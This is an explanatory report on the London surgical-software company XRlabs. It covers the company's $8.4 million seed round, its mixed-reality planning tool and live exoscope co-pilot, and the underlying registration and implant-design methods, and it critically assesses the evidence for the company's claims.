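# XRlabs and its $8.4 million seed round for an AI surgical co-pilot

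## The October 2026 funding round and what the company makes

XRlabs is a London company that makes software for surgeons. Ali Haddad, a practising neurosurgeon, founded it in 2024. Its first product, which surgeons already use, turns a patient's scans into a three-dimensional model that the surgical team can study and rehearse on before an operation. It is also developing a surgical co-pilot, software that interprets an operation as it happens and assists the surgeon, who stays in control.

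On 19 October 2026 XRlabs (2026) announced that it had raised $8.4 million in a seed round to develop and scale the co-pilot. A seed round is an early sale of shares in a young company, usually before it has substantial revenue. Playground Global, a venture capital firm in Palo Alto, California, led the round, and Eka Ventures, a London firm that had already backed XRlabs, also invested. Playground had announced a new fund in May, described in *Playground Global Announces $475 Million Fourth Fund* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised on it. The whole XRlabs round equals less than 2% of that fund.

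Most of the detail about the round comes from *XRlabs Raises $8.4 Million in Seed Funding Led by Playground Global* (2026), an article on Bipsiq, a small site that covers start-up funding. The article probably relies on what the company told the press. It also reports that Omar Ishrak, former chairman and chief executive of Medtronic, one of the world's largest makers of medical devices, is the new chair of the board. The board hires and supervises the chief executive, Haddad, who runs the company from day to day. Medtronic sells navigation systems to the operating theatres XRlabs hopes to enter and has long experience of getting devices past regulators. Ishrak's arrival gives a very small company access to people who know that business, but it is not evidence about the software.

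According to Bipsiq, XRlabs plans to spend the money on hiring engineers and clinical staff, seeking approval in the UK, Europe and the United States, and gathering clinical evidence through partner institutions on three continents. Bipsiq doesn't give dates or say how the money will be divided. $8.4 million is not much for all of this. If an employee costs $200,000 a year in total, a reasonable guess for this kind of engineering, the round would pay twenty people for about two years and leave nothing for trials or regulatory work.

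XRlabs also received computing time from the UK government's AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. Successful applicants get processor hours instead of cash. The obvious use for a company like XRlabs is training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers over many example images until its outputs are correct. Training on video takes far more computation than running the finished model in an operating theatre, and a small company would otherwise have to rent that capacity. Bipsiq doesn't give the size of the allocation in processor hours or pounds, so it is unclear how much it adds to the $8.4 million.

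### What the investors bought

In a typical seed round, the company creates new shares and sells them to investors. The money goes to the company rather than the founder, and existing shareholders end up with a smaller fraction of a company that now has more cash. The lead investor examines the business and negotiates the price and the rights attached to the shares. It usually invests the largest sum and often takes a board seat. Other investors then join on the terms it negotiated.

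The price is usually expressed as a valuation. If the two sides agree that the company is worth *V* before the investment, and the investors put in *I*, the company is worth *V* + *I* afterwards and the investors own *I* / (*V* + *I*) of it. For example, XRlabs would have been worth $42 million after the round if it sold a fifth of itself for $8.4 million, or $33.6 million if it sold a quarter. Neither Bipsiq nor VCBacked's start-up database entry, *XRlabs* (2026), gives the valuation or the size of the stake.

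The valuation may become public anyway. A UK company that issues shares has to file a *Return of allotment of shares* with Companies House, the public register of companies. The form lists how many shares the company issued, what the buyers paid for each, and what rights each class of share carries to dividends and to capital if the company winds up. Anyone can multiply the price of a new share by the total number of shares to get a rough valuation. The result will tend to be too high, because it values all shares at the same price, while investors' shares often carry better rights than the founder's. The method also fails if the investors bought shares in a parent company abroad, or paid now for shares that they will receive later.

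Investors at this stage often pay now for shares they receive later, which makes it harder to work out how much XRlabs has raised in total. The company announced an earlier seed round in February 2025, when it was still called XARlabs. XARlabs' *Adds Global Technology and Business Leaders Jacqui Rock and Eric Johnson* (2025) put that round at $2.3 million, led by the angel investor Eric Johnson, with Eka Ventures also investing. Having two seed rounds is not unusual, because "seed" refers loosely to a stage in a company's life. Simply adding the two rounds gives $10.7 million.

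The sum of the two rounds, $10.7 million, is the better estimate of XRlabs' total funding, though it needs confirmation from the company or the share register. The company described the first round as closed twenty months before the second, which had a different lead investor, and Bipsiq lists the rounds separately. VCBacked gives the total as $8.4 million, while including Johnson among the investors. It probably counted only the latest round. But the 2025 investors may have paid for a promise of shares that fell due in October 2026, and XRlabs may have included their money in the $8.4 million it announced. In that case, $8.4 million would be the correct total, and only $6.1 million of it would be new cash.

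Company records from before the October round show a tiny business. CorpSignals' *Xrlabs Ltd*, a commercial copy of Companies House data, lists an incorporation date of 23 January 2024, two employees, current assets of £785,328 and a single registered owner holding 75% or more. CorpSignals warns that its numbers are rounded and may be inaccurate, and the head count may leave out contractors and anyone on an American payroll. The owner's stake is a weak clue to the price the 2025 investors paid. If they already had their shares when the stake was recorded, their $2.3 million bought at most a quarter of the company, which would value it at $9.2 million or more. If they were still waiting for their shares, the price can't be estimated from the stake.

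### How a surgeon sees

Much of neurosurgery is microsurgery on vessels and nerves too fine to handle safely with the naked eye, often at the bottom of a narrow opening. Surgeons usually use an operating microscope, which hangs over the patient on a heavy arm and shines light into the opening. Its two eyepieces show slightly different views, so the surgeon sees depth. The surgeon has to keep both eyes at the eyepieces, which largely fixes the posture of the head and neck, and has to look away from the patient to see a scan on the wall.

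An exoscope has no eyepieces. A camera above the patient sends a magnified picture to a large screen, in three dimensions if the surgeon wears suitable glasses. The surgeon can sit upright, and everyone in the room sees the same picture. The picture is digital video, which also suits a software company because a computer can copy it without anyone touching the optics. Many newer microscopes have cameras too, but a surgeon using an exoscope works from the video itself. This is presumably why XRlabs began its live work with exoscopes.

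A mixed-reality headset goes a step further and puts the screen on the surgeon's face. It places virtual objects in the wearer's view of the real room. In some headsets the wearer looks through clear lenses onto which the device projects an image. In others, such as Apple's Vision Pro, cameras on the outside film the room and small screens inside display it, with the virtual objects added. Either way the headset has to keep measuring its own position as the head turns, or the objects would drift. (Extended reality, the "XR" in the company's name, is the wider term. It also covers virtual reality, in which the wearer does not see the room at all.)

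Pitt Neurosurgery's *Surreality Lab Advances Mixed-Reality Surgery From the Lab to the OR* (2026) gives an example from outside the company. Surgeons in Pittsburgh wore Vision Pro headsets while removing a pituitary tumour, and moved and adjusted CT scans in mid-air with their hands. Without the headset, a surgeon may have to leave the sterile area to reposition an image, then scrub in again. So a headset can be useful in the operating theatre even if its software only displays images, without analysing the operation. XRlabs is attempting more. At Lenox Hill Hospital in New York, early in 2026, surgeons used its software with an exoscope, a Vision Pro, instrument tracking and speech control together. One of them praised the combination in NeuroNews' *XRlabs achieves first-in-human neurosurgical use of physical AI on Orbeye exoscope*.

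### XRlabs SIM: before the operation

The product in use is XRlabs SIM, formerly simXAR. It starts from CT and MRI scans, which produce stacks of flat grey slices through the body. A surgeon traditionally scrolls through the slices and pictures the anatomy in three dimensions, which takes training and is hard to share with colleagues. XRlabs SIM builds a three-dimensional model from the slices and displays it in a headset, where several people can examine it and practise the surgical approach. *XRlabs SIM* (Mullich, 2025), an article for TIME, reported that medical professionals in the UK, the United States and Turkey had adopted the product.

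The central step in building such a model is segmentation, which means marking which pixels of an image, or which points of a scan, belong to which structure. A CT scan is a three-dimensional grid of small blocks, each with a brightness, and segmentation gives every block a label, such as bone, artery, tumour or none of these. Once the blocks are labelled, drawing a surface round the arteries is routine, and the headset can show them in red and hide the skull. Bone is fairly easy to label because it is much brighter on CT than what surrounds it. A tumour with a blurred edge is harder, and two experts may well draw its boundary in different places. Any labelling error carries over into the model, where it looks as solid as the rest.

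A model floating in the middle of the room is good enough for planning. Laying it over the patient, so that the tumour in the model sits where the tumour in the head is, takes registration: aligning a 3D model made from scans with the patient's actual body. In the simplest version someone picks out a few landmarks that appear both in the scan and on the patient, for instance the bridge of the nose and the corners of the eyes. Call their positions in the scan *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and their positions in the room *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. The computer looks for the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that make the total squared mismatch

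Σ ‖*R* *p*ᵢ + *t* − *q*ᵢ‖²

as small as possible, and then moves the whole model by that rotation and shift. Three landmarks that do not lie on one line are enough in principle, and extra ones help to average out mistakes in the measurements.

This method has two problems in the brain. Landmarks on the face are some distance from a target deep in the head, and the displacement caused by a small angular error grows with distance. One degree of misalignment moves a point 100 millimetres away by about 1.7 millimetres. The method also assumes that nothing has changed shape since the scan. When a surgeon opens the skull and fluid drains out, the brain sags, so a model that fitted at the start of the operation fits less well an hour later.

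Many systems use markers to help with registration. These are reflective balls or printed patterns attached near the patient for a camera to find. In February 2025, XARlabs advertised that simXAR worked without markers and called its precision unparalleled, but it gave no error in millimetres. Leaving markers out is convenient because they take time and get in the way, but only measurement could show whether doing so reduces accuracy.

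### SurgicalOS: during the operation

The October money is mainly for the other product, SurgicalOS. Bipsiq describes it as a platform that will combine live surgical video, navigation data (the position of an instrument in relation to the patient's scans) and medical images into one view that takes account of the patient's anatomy. In a release of 5 January, XRlabs (2026) described it as a retrofit layer, meaning software and computing hardware that a hospital adds to equipment it already owns, without altering that equipment. Despite its name, it is not an operating system like Windows. XRlabs said then that the system was not commercially available, and Bipsiq reported the same in October.

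A system like this has to process each camera frame in several steps. It copies the frame and runs a trained model on it, a step known as inference, to work out what is in view. This again involves segmentation, but of moving colour video with blood, smoke and glare in the picture, rather than a still grey scan. The system finds the instruments and matches them to those in the previous frame. To show anything from the scans, it also needs an up-to-date registration. It then draws the result on a screen or in a headset, and by that time the next frame has arrived.

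The matching step is instrument tracking, which means following the position of surgical tools from one video frame to the next. If two similar forceps cross and one passes behind the other, a program that analyzes each frame separately may mix them up after they cross, or lose one. A tracker records each tool's position and motion, predicts where it will appear next, and uses that prediction to tell the tools apart.

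All this takes time, and the delay between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the display is called latency. If an instrument tip is moving at 20 millimetres a second and the picture arrives a tenth of a second late, the tip is 2 millimetres past where the surgeon sees it. That is more than the width of many arteries that neurosurgeons work around. A high frame rate does not remove the delay. At sixty frames a second, a new picture comes every 16.7 milliseconds. A computer that needs 50 milliseconds to process each picture can keep up by working on several at once, as a production line does, but each still comes out 50 milliseconds late.

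Designers can therefore show the live video immediately and add the labels when they are ready, but the labels then trail behind moving tools. Or they can delay the video until the labels are done, which keeps the two aligned but means surgeons see their own hand movements slightly late. The first option is safer if the software fails, since the surgeon still has an ordinary picture.

XRlabs tries to reduce latency by processing video near the camera. In its January release, it said it was using Jetson Thor, a compact computer that the chipmaker NVIDIA designed for running AI models inside machines, so the video does not have to travel to a distant data centre and back. XRlabs called the result low-latency but gave no figure. In its March release, carried by TMCnet (2026), the company said the system worked on live video without any modification to the ORBEYE, the exoscope at Lenox Hill.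 That would appeal to a hospital that has already paid for an exoscope, but it leaves XRlabs dependent on the video that other manufacturers' equipment produces, including any delay already in the signal.

Some of the planned features go beyond labelling the picture. In January, XRlabs wrote of "intent-aware automation", such as a view that would adjust to what the surgeon is doing so that nobody has to stop and move it. A surgeon can ignore a wrong label more easily than a view that shifts at the wrong moment, so this kind of assistance ought to meet a higher standard of reliability, even though the surgeon stays in control of the instruments.

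The two products share some technology, but a good record with XRlabs SIM is weak evidence about SurgicalOS. A planning model can take minutes to prepare, and a surgeon can compare it with the original scans and discard it if it looks wrong. The co-pilot has to process each frame in a fraction of a second, and the surgeon has no time to check its output while cutting. XRlabs tends not to distinguish the two in its marketing, which calls both Surgical Intelligence. When XRlabs (2025) announced in October 2025 that TIME had named XRlabs SIM, the planning tool, one of its best inventions of the year, it described itself as building a universal operating system for surgery. In June 2026 XRlabs said that surgeons had used its "platform" in over one hundred cases on three continents, but not how many involved each product. In January it had described its live system as in early-stage clinical evaluation,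 so most of those cases were presumably planning.

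## 2024 and 2025: planning operations and designing skull implants

Before XRlabs, Haddad co-founded GoodSAM, an app that sends volunteer first responders to emergencies, according to London Tech Week's *Ali Haddad*, a speaker profile from June 2025. He then developed simXAR, the planning software, on the NHS Clinical Entrepreneur Programme, which helps health-service staff start companies. His company, XRlabs, was first called XARlabs.

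In King's College London's *XARLabs is revolutionising surgery with mixed reality at LIHE* (2024), Haddad described himself as "a team of one", working more or less out of a garage. At a conference he met Nicolas Huber of the London Institute for Healthcare Engineering, a hub for medical technology companies at King's, who invited him to see the building. By December 2024 XARlabs had moved in, and a team photograph showed five people. One was Takrim Titas, a new graduate of the university's healthcare engineering course, whose work covered "everything from app development to 3D segmentations".

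Haddad's employer, Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, which runs several London hospitals, was the first hospital organisation known to have used simXAR routinely. Digital Health's *Neurosurgeons at Imperial introduce mixed reality technology* (2024) reported the introduction that September. NHS England had funded a training tool, which the surgeons then began using in some consultations too. The surgeon and the patient each wore a Magic Leap 2, a headset with see-through lenses, and looked at the same model of the patient's anatomy.

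Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *NHS neurosurgeons introducing cutting-edge, mixed reality technology to improve care* describes two patients. Matthew survived a brain haemorrhage in 2023. After he recovered, the team used his scans to build its first detailed model, which was for teaching. Jacqueline saw a model of her aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, before her operation. It helped her understand the procedure, but the surgeons based their decisions on the trust's existing imaging and software. That is a sensible way to introduce an unproven tool, but it means that her good recovery is not evidence that simXAR improved the surgery.

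XARlabs (2025) announced its $2.3 million seed round on 10 February 2025, and the lead investor, Eric Johnson, joined the board along with Jacqui Rock, a commercial executive. The company planned to use the money to take simXAR abroad and develop it further for training, planning and live visualisation. Eleven days after the announcement, surgeons in London and Pennsylvania wore headsets to discuss a patient whose tumour extended from the eye socket to the brain. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *UK and US neurosurgeons in mixed reality first* describes them walking around, and into, the same model.

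It is hard to tell how widely hospitals adopted the product. The London Tech Week profile credits Haddad with "widespread adoption across the NHS", but four months earlier XARlabs had mentioned integrating simXAR at "an NHS hospital". TIME's list of countries with users (the UK, the United States and Turkey) is consistent with the three places that had a published account of simXAR in use by then, which were Imperial, Penn State and a hospital in Ankara. There may be others, but none of these accounts gives a number of regular users.

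The company changed its name in the second half of 2025. It was still called XARlabs at London Tech Week in June. According to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/030* (2025), simXAR Ltd applied to register XRLABS as a trade mark on 18 July. The application covers surgical robots and prosthetic implants as well as software, though applicants often list far more than they make. By 9 October the company was using its new name, XRlabs, and a new product name, XRlabs SIM, in its announcement about TIME's Best Inventions.

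Camilla Dolan of Eka Ventures, one of the company's investors, called the TIME listing a defining moment for the surgical technology industry. That is generous, since the list had 300 inventions and another 100 special mentions, according to InPublishing's *TIME reveals best inventions of 2025*. TIME's *The Best Inventions of 2025* (2025) includes an infrared hair dryer and an adaptive lip balm. The magazine took nominations from its editors and correspondents and accepted applications online, according to TIME's description quoted in *TIME names Innovea a Best Invention of 2025* by World Coffee Research, another winner. A place on the list shows that journalists found the product interesting, but they did not test it clinically.

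### From scan to headset

XRlabs has not described its processing in detail, but any product of this kind has to go through much the same steps. *Mixed Reality-Assisted Endoscopic Dacryocystorhinostomy for Post-Traumatic Nasolacrimal Obstruction* (2026), a case report on a tear-duct operation in a patient with badly distorted facial bones, is a useful public example because it names the program used at each step. The surgeon wore the same headset as the Imperial team.

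A CT scan of the head with 300 slices, each 512 by 512 points, contains about 79 million brightness values. CT shows bone well and MRI shows soft tissue well, so a model that combines them requires aligning the two scans with each other before aligning them with the patient. Getting the scans can also be hard. The anaesthetist Sibel Saydam told Bilkent City Hospital (2024) that the team had to give the conjoined babies treated in Ankara general anaesthetics three times just for CT, MRI and other investigations.

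The next step, segmentation, can still require manual work. *Mixed Reality for Cranial Neurosurgical Planning* (Colombo, Regli and colleagues, 2023) covered 107 models that a Zurich hospital prepared for brain operations with a certified commercial system. The system included a fully automatic algorithm, but staff still had to add semi-automatic or manual segmentation where necessary. XRlabs says AI does the conversion in its own product, though Titas's job description suggests that people at the company did at least some segmentation in 2024. Someone who knows anatomy ought to check the labels, but manual work affects how cheaply the company can serve many hospitals.

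Software then converts the labelled grid into a surface. It usually takes each group of eight neighbouring points, which form the corners of a tiny cube, and checks which corners lie inside the structure. If some are inside and some outside, the surface must pass through that cube, so it draws one or more small triangles there. Together the triangles form a mesh. The mesh from a head scan can have millions of triangles, along with stray specks where noise in the scan looked like bone. In the tear-duct case, the team removed the specks and then reduced the number of triangles, before assembling the skull, tear sac and nasal cavity into one file.

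Using fewer triangles does little harm on the broad curve of a skull, where a few large ones describe the shape almost as well as many small ones. It is riskier on a thin artery, which may look narrower than it is or appear broken into pieces if the triangles are about as wide as the artery. A good planning tool therefore needs to simplify different structures by different amounts.

The last step is rendering, or drawing the mesh. The headset needs a slightly different image for each eye, and it needs new ones many times a second as the wearer's head moves. A workstation can draw these images and stream them to the headset, and NVIDIA publishes software that does this for the Magic Leap 2. The headset can also draw them itself. In February 2025, XARlabs advertised simXAR as the only mixed-reality tool in healthcare that combined on-device rendering with markerless tracking. On-device rendering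 saves a hospital from buying a powerful computer and depending on a network, which fits the company's ambition to serve poorer hospitals. But a headset has much less computing power than a workstation, so the mesh has to be simpler.

### Registration without markers

A surgeon can study the model without further steps, but laying it over the patient also requires registration. XARlabs was still developing this in December 2024, according to King's College London. In September 2024, Haddad told Digital Health that he hoped to run clinical trials of real-time use within a couple of years.

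When a surgeon has picked out matching landmarks in the scan and on the patient, *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ, the computer can find the best alignment exactly. It first subtracts from each set of points its own average, *p̄* or *q̄*. This takes the shift out of the problem and leaves only the rotation *R*, which has to make

Σ ‖*R*(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) − (*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)‖²

as small as possible. The computer then builds a 3-by-3 matrix from the centred points,

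*H* = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)(*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)ᵀ

and splits it into three factors, *H* = *U S V*ᵀ, with a standard procedure called singular value decomposition. *U* and *V* describe rotations or reflections, and *S* describes stretching. The best rotation is *R* = *V D U*ᵀ, and the shift follows as *t* = *q̄* − *R p̄*. *D* is a matrix that leaves everything unchanged, except that its last entry becomes −1 when the answer would otherwise be a mirror image of the patient.

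The calculation is quick and exact, so the errors come from marking the landmarks. If small mistakes there leave the model turned by an angle *θ*, a point at distance *d* from the centre of the rotation moves by 2*d* sin(*θ*/2). With a 2-degree error, a point 30 millimetres from the centre moves by about 1 millimetre, and one 100 millimetres away moves by about 3.5 millimetres. A fit that looks good on the face can still be that far off deep in the head.

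*Effect of marker position and size on the registration accuracy of HoloLens* (2021) argues that headsets must be at least as accurate as conventional navigation systems before surgeons use them for guidance. It puts the errors of approved systems from Brainlab and Medtronic at no more than 2 degrees in the angle of an instrument's path and 2 millimetres in position.

Alignment is harder without markers. A depth camera on the headset can measure thousands of points on the patient's skin, but their matching points in the scan are unknown. A common solution is to guess that each measured point matches the nearest point on the scan's surface. The program solves the alignment as above using these pairs, moves the model, and then pairs the points again, repeating the process until the fit stops improving. This method needs a reasonable starting position, or it may settle on a wrong fit. It is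 also less reliable on smooth, rounded areas such as the top of the head, which match almost as well after a slight turn.

Baik (2025) tested a broadly similar markerless method in live surgery, using only a headset's depth measurements. A person supplied the rough starting position and the program refined it. The median error was 3.9 millimetres overall, with 3.2 for feet, 4.3 for the ear and 5.3 for the lower leg. These were not brain operations and the software was not XRlabs', so simXAR's accuracy may have differed, but the results are a rough guide to what a careful team could achieve at the time.

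Extra work on tracking can improve accuracy. *Neuro-oncological augmented reality planning for intracranial tumor resection* (2023) put the tracking error of consumer headsets at about 2 centimetres, far too much for a brain operation, but reported that a purpose-built system closely matched conventional navigation. Accuracy is difficult to compare across products. *Assessment of Accuracy of Mixed Reality Device for Neuronavigation* (2023) reported a lack of evidence comparing the technology with standard navigation, and *Intra-operative applications of augmented reality in glioma surgery* (2023), a review of brain-tumour operations, found that research teams used several terms for positional error. Researchers are still doing basic comparisons. In November 2026, Nasir, Cercenelli and colleagues published *Head-to-Head Comparison of Magic Leap 2 and HoloLens 2*, a feasibility study on replicas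 of patients' anatomy.

### Ankara, July 2024: Mirha and Minal

simXAR became known through the separation of Mirha and Minal, baby girls from Pakistan who were craniopagus twins (joined at the head). Noor ul Owase Jeelani, a paediatric neurosurgeon at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, led the operation. He founded Gemini Untwined, a charity that helps treat such twins around the world. The charity had tried to raise money for surgery in London, but fundraising was slow, so Jeelani approached the Turkish president's office and Turkey agreed to take the case.

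The twins arrived at Bilkent City Hospital in Ankara in May 2024, aged eight months. Surgeons first placed balloons under the skin of their heads and filled them a little every week for about two months, so there would be enough skin to cover both brains. The final operation, on 19 July, lasted 14 hours and involved 60 staff. Both girls recovered, and Gemini Untwined's *Mirha and Minal* (2024) lists the operation as the charity's eighth successful separation.

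According to Gemini Untwined, the British and Turkish teams used simXAR to create a detailed model of the twins' anatomy, which let the surgeons visualise and rehearse the operation. The twins shared important blood vessels, so the surgeons had to work out which to divide and in what order, and people in two countries had to agree on the plan. A model that several people can examine and take apart together would help them discuss those decisions.

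The charity also wrote that the model improved precision and safety, but it gave no measurement, and it is hard to see how it could have, since there was no similar pair of twins whose surgeons planned without simXAR. The charity had succeeded seven times before, apparently without this software. Surgeons, anaesthetists and the twins' parents all describe the case in Bilkent City Hospital's long account, and none of them mentions simXAR. The software may still have helped, as people rarely credit planning software. But the hospital's account supports only the date, the place and the outcome, and the claims about the software's role come from the charity and the company.

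The published accounts also differ on whether the girls shared brain tissue. Harun Demirci, the Turkish neurosurgeon, told the hospital that the team was lucky because the girls' brain tissues were independent, but a press list from Gemini Untwined describes the girls as sharing brain tissue. Separating only vessels is a different task from dividing brain, so the disagreement affects any judgment of how much a rehearsal could have contributed.

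Surgeons had also used virtual planning for this kind of surgery before. Great Ormond Street Hospital had used virtual reality and 3D printing for Safa and Marwa, an earlier pair of twins from Pakistan. *Doctors Leverage VR to Separate Conjoined Twins* (Cureton, 2022) reported that surgeons in Brazil and London prepared to separate the three-year-old Lima brothers in 2022 with virtual models made from CT and MRI scans. simXAR added mixed reality, which let colleagues see one another as they worked. This is convenient, though probably a smaller step than the earlier move from flat slices to a three-dimensional model.

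### Abu Dhabi, 2025: Mercy and Goodness

In XRlabs' next conjoined-twin case, the software also helped design skull implants that the patients received. The twins, Mercy and Goodness, came from Ekiti State in Nigeria and had fused skulls, shared brain tissue and connected blood vessels. Jeelani's team operated on them at Sheikh Khalifa Medical City in Abu Dhabi in 2025, when they were 19 months old. Gemini Untwined reported four procedures over four months and four days, involving more than 60 staff. The last procedure took 12 hours. Both girls recovered and returned home.

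XRlabs reported in June 2026 that the surgeons had rehearsed the final operation on its platform, mapping the twins' blood vessels and nerves in a shared virtual environment. It also described the design of the rigid implants that cover the brain where separation leaves a large gap in each child's skull. The software displayed the CT data as a 3D model in the headset, and an AI model trained on the head shapes of infants of similar age generated a proposed curvature for the missing part. XRlabs wrote that this took seconds and removed the need for manual design.

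Gemini Untwined's *Mercy and Goodness* confirms part of this. The charity wrote that implants were designed with mixed reality for the first time, and that overlaying the CT data on 3D models helped surgeons plan the reconstruction. It did not name XRlabs or describe a model trained on infant heads, though its separate news item lists "artificial intelligence modelling" among the tools. The charity describes surgeons planning with technology that shows them the anatomy, whereas the company credits the AI with the design. Both could be true if the software proposed a shape and the surgeons adjusted or approved it.

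The team also positioned the children so that gravity would draw the brains apart, instead of using the usual metal retractors, and began stretching the skin earlier and more gradually, which avoided skin grafts. With so many changes at once, in one pair of twins, nobody can say how much the implants or the rehearsal contributed to the result.

### How a model can predict missing skull

If a patient has lost bone on one side of the head, a designer can copy the other side and flip it. This often fails for craniopagus twins, because the gap may cross the middle of the head and there is no earlier scan of a complete skull. The designer has to estimate what each child's skull would have looked like if it had grown separately.

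XRlabs has not published its method. One well-established technique that fits the company's description is a statistical shape model. To build one, researchers collect scans of many normal heads and place the same set of points on each, so that point 400, say, is always at the same anatomical position. Each head then becomes one long list of coordinates. Averaging the lists gives a mean head, *x̄*. The differences between heads follow patterns, because the coordinates don't vary independently: a head that is long at the front tends to be long at the back. A procedure called principal component analysis finds the most important patterns, known as modes of variation. Any plausible head *x* is then approximately

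*x* = *x̄* + *b*₁*φ*₁ + *b*₂*φ*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*φ*ₖ

where each *φ* is a mode and each *b* is a weight that controls how strongly this head shows it. A few dozen weights can describe a shape that originally took thousands of numbers.

To fill a gap, the program looks only at the points where the patient still has bone. It searches for the weights that reproduce those points well without making the head too unusual:

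minimise ‖*x*ₒ − *x̄*ₒ − Σ *b*ⱼ*φ*ⱼ,ₒ‖² / *σ*² + Σ *b*ⱼ² / *λ*ⱼ

Here the subscript *o* means "observed points only", *σ* is the typical measurement error, and *λ*ⱼ is how much mode *j* varies among the normal heads. The program then puts the same weights into the full model to fill in the missing points.

In a toy example, the only mode is head length. One unit of it moves a point on the forehead 2 millimetres forward and a point at the back of the head 3 millimetres backward. The patient's forehead is 4 millimetres further forward than average, and the back of the skull is missing. Matching the forehead exactly would need a weight of 2, which would put the back of the head 6 millimetres beyond the average. But if the measurement error is 1 millimetre and the mode has a variance of 1, the best weight is (2 × 4) / (2² + 1), or 1.6, and the prediction is 4.8 millimetres. The method relies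 mostly on the patient's own bone, but moves the prediction slightly towards the average head to allow for measurement error.

The implant is the part of the predicted skull that the patient lacks. Software cuts it out, gives it thickness and shapes the edge to fit the existing bone. The calculation can take seconds once the model exists, but a manufacturer then has to make the implant.

Conjoined twins are a hard case for this technique. It relies on the visible and missing parts having the same relationship in the patient as in normal heads, which may well not be true of a skull that grew fused to another. The training data could also be a problem, because doctors avoid giving healthy infants CT scans due to the radiation, so scans of normal infant skulls are scarce. "Head shapes" might mean the outer surface of the head, in which case the software would also have to estimate the thickness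 of the skin. XRlabs has not disclosed how many heads it used or how closely the finished implants fitted. A neural network trained to complete damaged skulls would also match the company's description, and the same questions would apply to it.

### The "world first" claim

The claim has changed over time. In June 2025, London Tech Week's profile credited Haddad with the world's first automated mixed-reality prosthesis design. In the TIME announcement that October, XRlabs advertised algorithms that "instantly design patient-specific implants". In the headline of the June 2026 release, the claim is a world first in AI-designed implants for separating conjoined twins, but in the opening paragraph it is a world first in AI-designed, patient-specific implants "using extended reality technology".

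The claim would be false without its qualifications, because researchers were designing skull implants automatically well before XRlabs existed. In 2020, a public competition called AutoImplant was held with MICCAI, a major conference on medical image computing. Entrants received digital skulls with artificial holes and wrote programs to produce the missing piece. Most used neural networks. The organisers ran a second edition in 2021.

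Earlier research had also combined headsets with custom-made skull repairs. *Augmented Reality-Assisted Craniotomy for Parasagittal and Convexity En Plaque Meningiomas* (2021) reports a laboratory study in which a headset guided users as they cut an opening in a skull and fitted a custom-made piece into it. This differs from XRlabs' work because the headset helped users place the piece, not design it. The researchers had not yet tried the system on patients.

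The combination may well be a first: an AI model proposes the implant, surgeons work with it in a headset, and the patients are infants just separated at the head. The charity Gemini Untwined made a similar claim, but it was XRlabs' partner in the operation, so it is not independent. There are few possible rivals, however, since the charity counts only nine successful separations. A more useful study would test whether XRlabs' implants fit as well as those that engineers design by hand for ordinary skull defects, which are far more common.

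The speed also matters less than XRlabs' emphasis on it suggests. Treatment took over four months, and manufacturing an implant takes much longer than a few seconds, so saving some hours of design would hardly have changed the schedule. Speed would matter more for a patient who needed an implant urgently, and it could also let surgeons compare several shapes in one sitting.

### Does planning in mixed reality improve operations?

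Since the twin separations can't settle this, the best evidence comes from research on similar products. *Role of eXtended Reality use in medical imaging interpretation for pre-surgical planning* (Kantor, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) is an optimistic review of the field, and cites studies in which planning with 3D models or headsets shortened procedures and reduced blood loss. In the most persuasive example, doctors who rehearsed complex operations inside blood vessels on a simulation of the actual patient needed less time, X-ray exposure and contrast dye than a control group who prepared without one.

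But Kantor and colleagues also found that most studies came from a single institution, included few participants and relied on subjective judgements. Surgeons who enjoy a headset will tend to rate it highly for confidence and understanding, whether or not patients do better. Much of the evidence is also about different technology, as 85 of the review's selected papers dealt with virtual reality and only 32 with mixed reality. Working inside a vessel with a catheter is also quite unlike opening a skull, so a gain in one may not carry over to the other.

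The more recent *Extended Reality for Enhancing Surgery* (Zachmann, Haddawy and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that planning of this kind decreases operating time and blood loss, but with less support. The claim appears in a short passage of the introduction. The paper grew out of a seminar and aims to encourage more research, and it does not systematically review trials. It mainly covers the use of extended reality during operations, which it describes as still in its infancy.

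The studies in neurosurgery are mostly early ones. Colombo and colleagues tested whether a planning system was usable. *Neuro-oncological augmented reality planning for intracranial tumor resection* compared augmented reality with conventional navigation and found that surgeons planned tumour removal faster and more accurately with augmented reality. This is encouraging, but it was a pilot study and it measured planning, not how patients fared afterwards. Crispi, Peat and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed reality with 3D brain imaging for patient consultation in neurosurgery*, studied something close to what Imperial does with simXAR. Theirs was a stage 2a study under IDEAL, a framework for testing new surgical techniques. At that stage researchers are still refining the technique on small numbers of patients, and a full comparison with standard care comes at stage 3.

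A convincing trial would also need to compare the headset with the same segmented 3D model on a monitor, not just with flat scan slices. A headset gives the surgeon both the model and an immersive view of it, and much of the benefit might come from the model, which a hospital could show on an ordinary screen for less money. Brain tumours and aneurysms are common enough for such a trial, unlike twin separations.

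XRlabs SIM itself seems to have no peer-reviewed results. Searches of PubMed's open-access papers for simXAR and for Haddad found no study of the product. They could have missed a paper behind a paywall, but a company with a good published trial would probably have mentioned it alongside the TIME award. Based on evidence from similar products, XRlabs SIM probably helps surgeons understand difficult anatomy and explain it to patients, but it is unknown whether it makes operations shorter or safer.

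## Early 2026: sending live exoscope video to a headset

On 18 March 2026, at NVIDIA's GTC conference in San Jose, XRlabs (2026) announced that surgeons had used its live system on a patient for the first time. David Langer, chair of neurosurgery at Lenox Hill Hospital in New York, operated there with Randy D'Amico, an assistant professor at the Zucker School of Medicine. They used Olympus's ORBEYE exoscope, and XRlabs' software processed the live video and streamed it to an Apple Vision Pro.

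XRlabs published the technical details in an engineering post, *Building an ST 2110 Operator for NVIDIA Holoscan* (2026), eight days before the announcement. The post names neither the hospital nor the exoscope, but it is almost certainly about the same operation, because it describes a first neurosurgical use on a patient with the same kind of equipment. According to XRlabs, the procedure lasted several hours and the surgeon operated directly from the headset view.

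Neither account gives the patient's diagnosis or outcome, or how much of the operation the surgeon did in the headset. The company's release quotes Langer as saying that "this technology delivered", and NeuroNews attributed the main claims in its coverage to the same release. A first-in-human use can show that a system works well enough to try on a patient, but not that the patient did better because of it.

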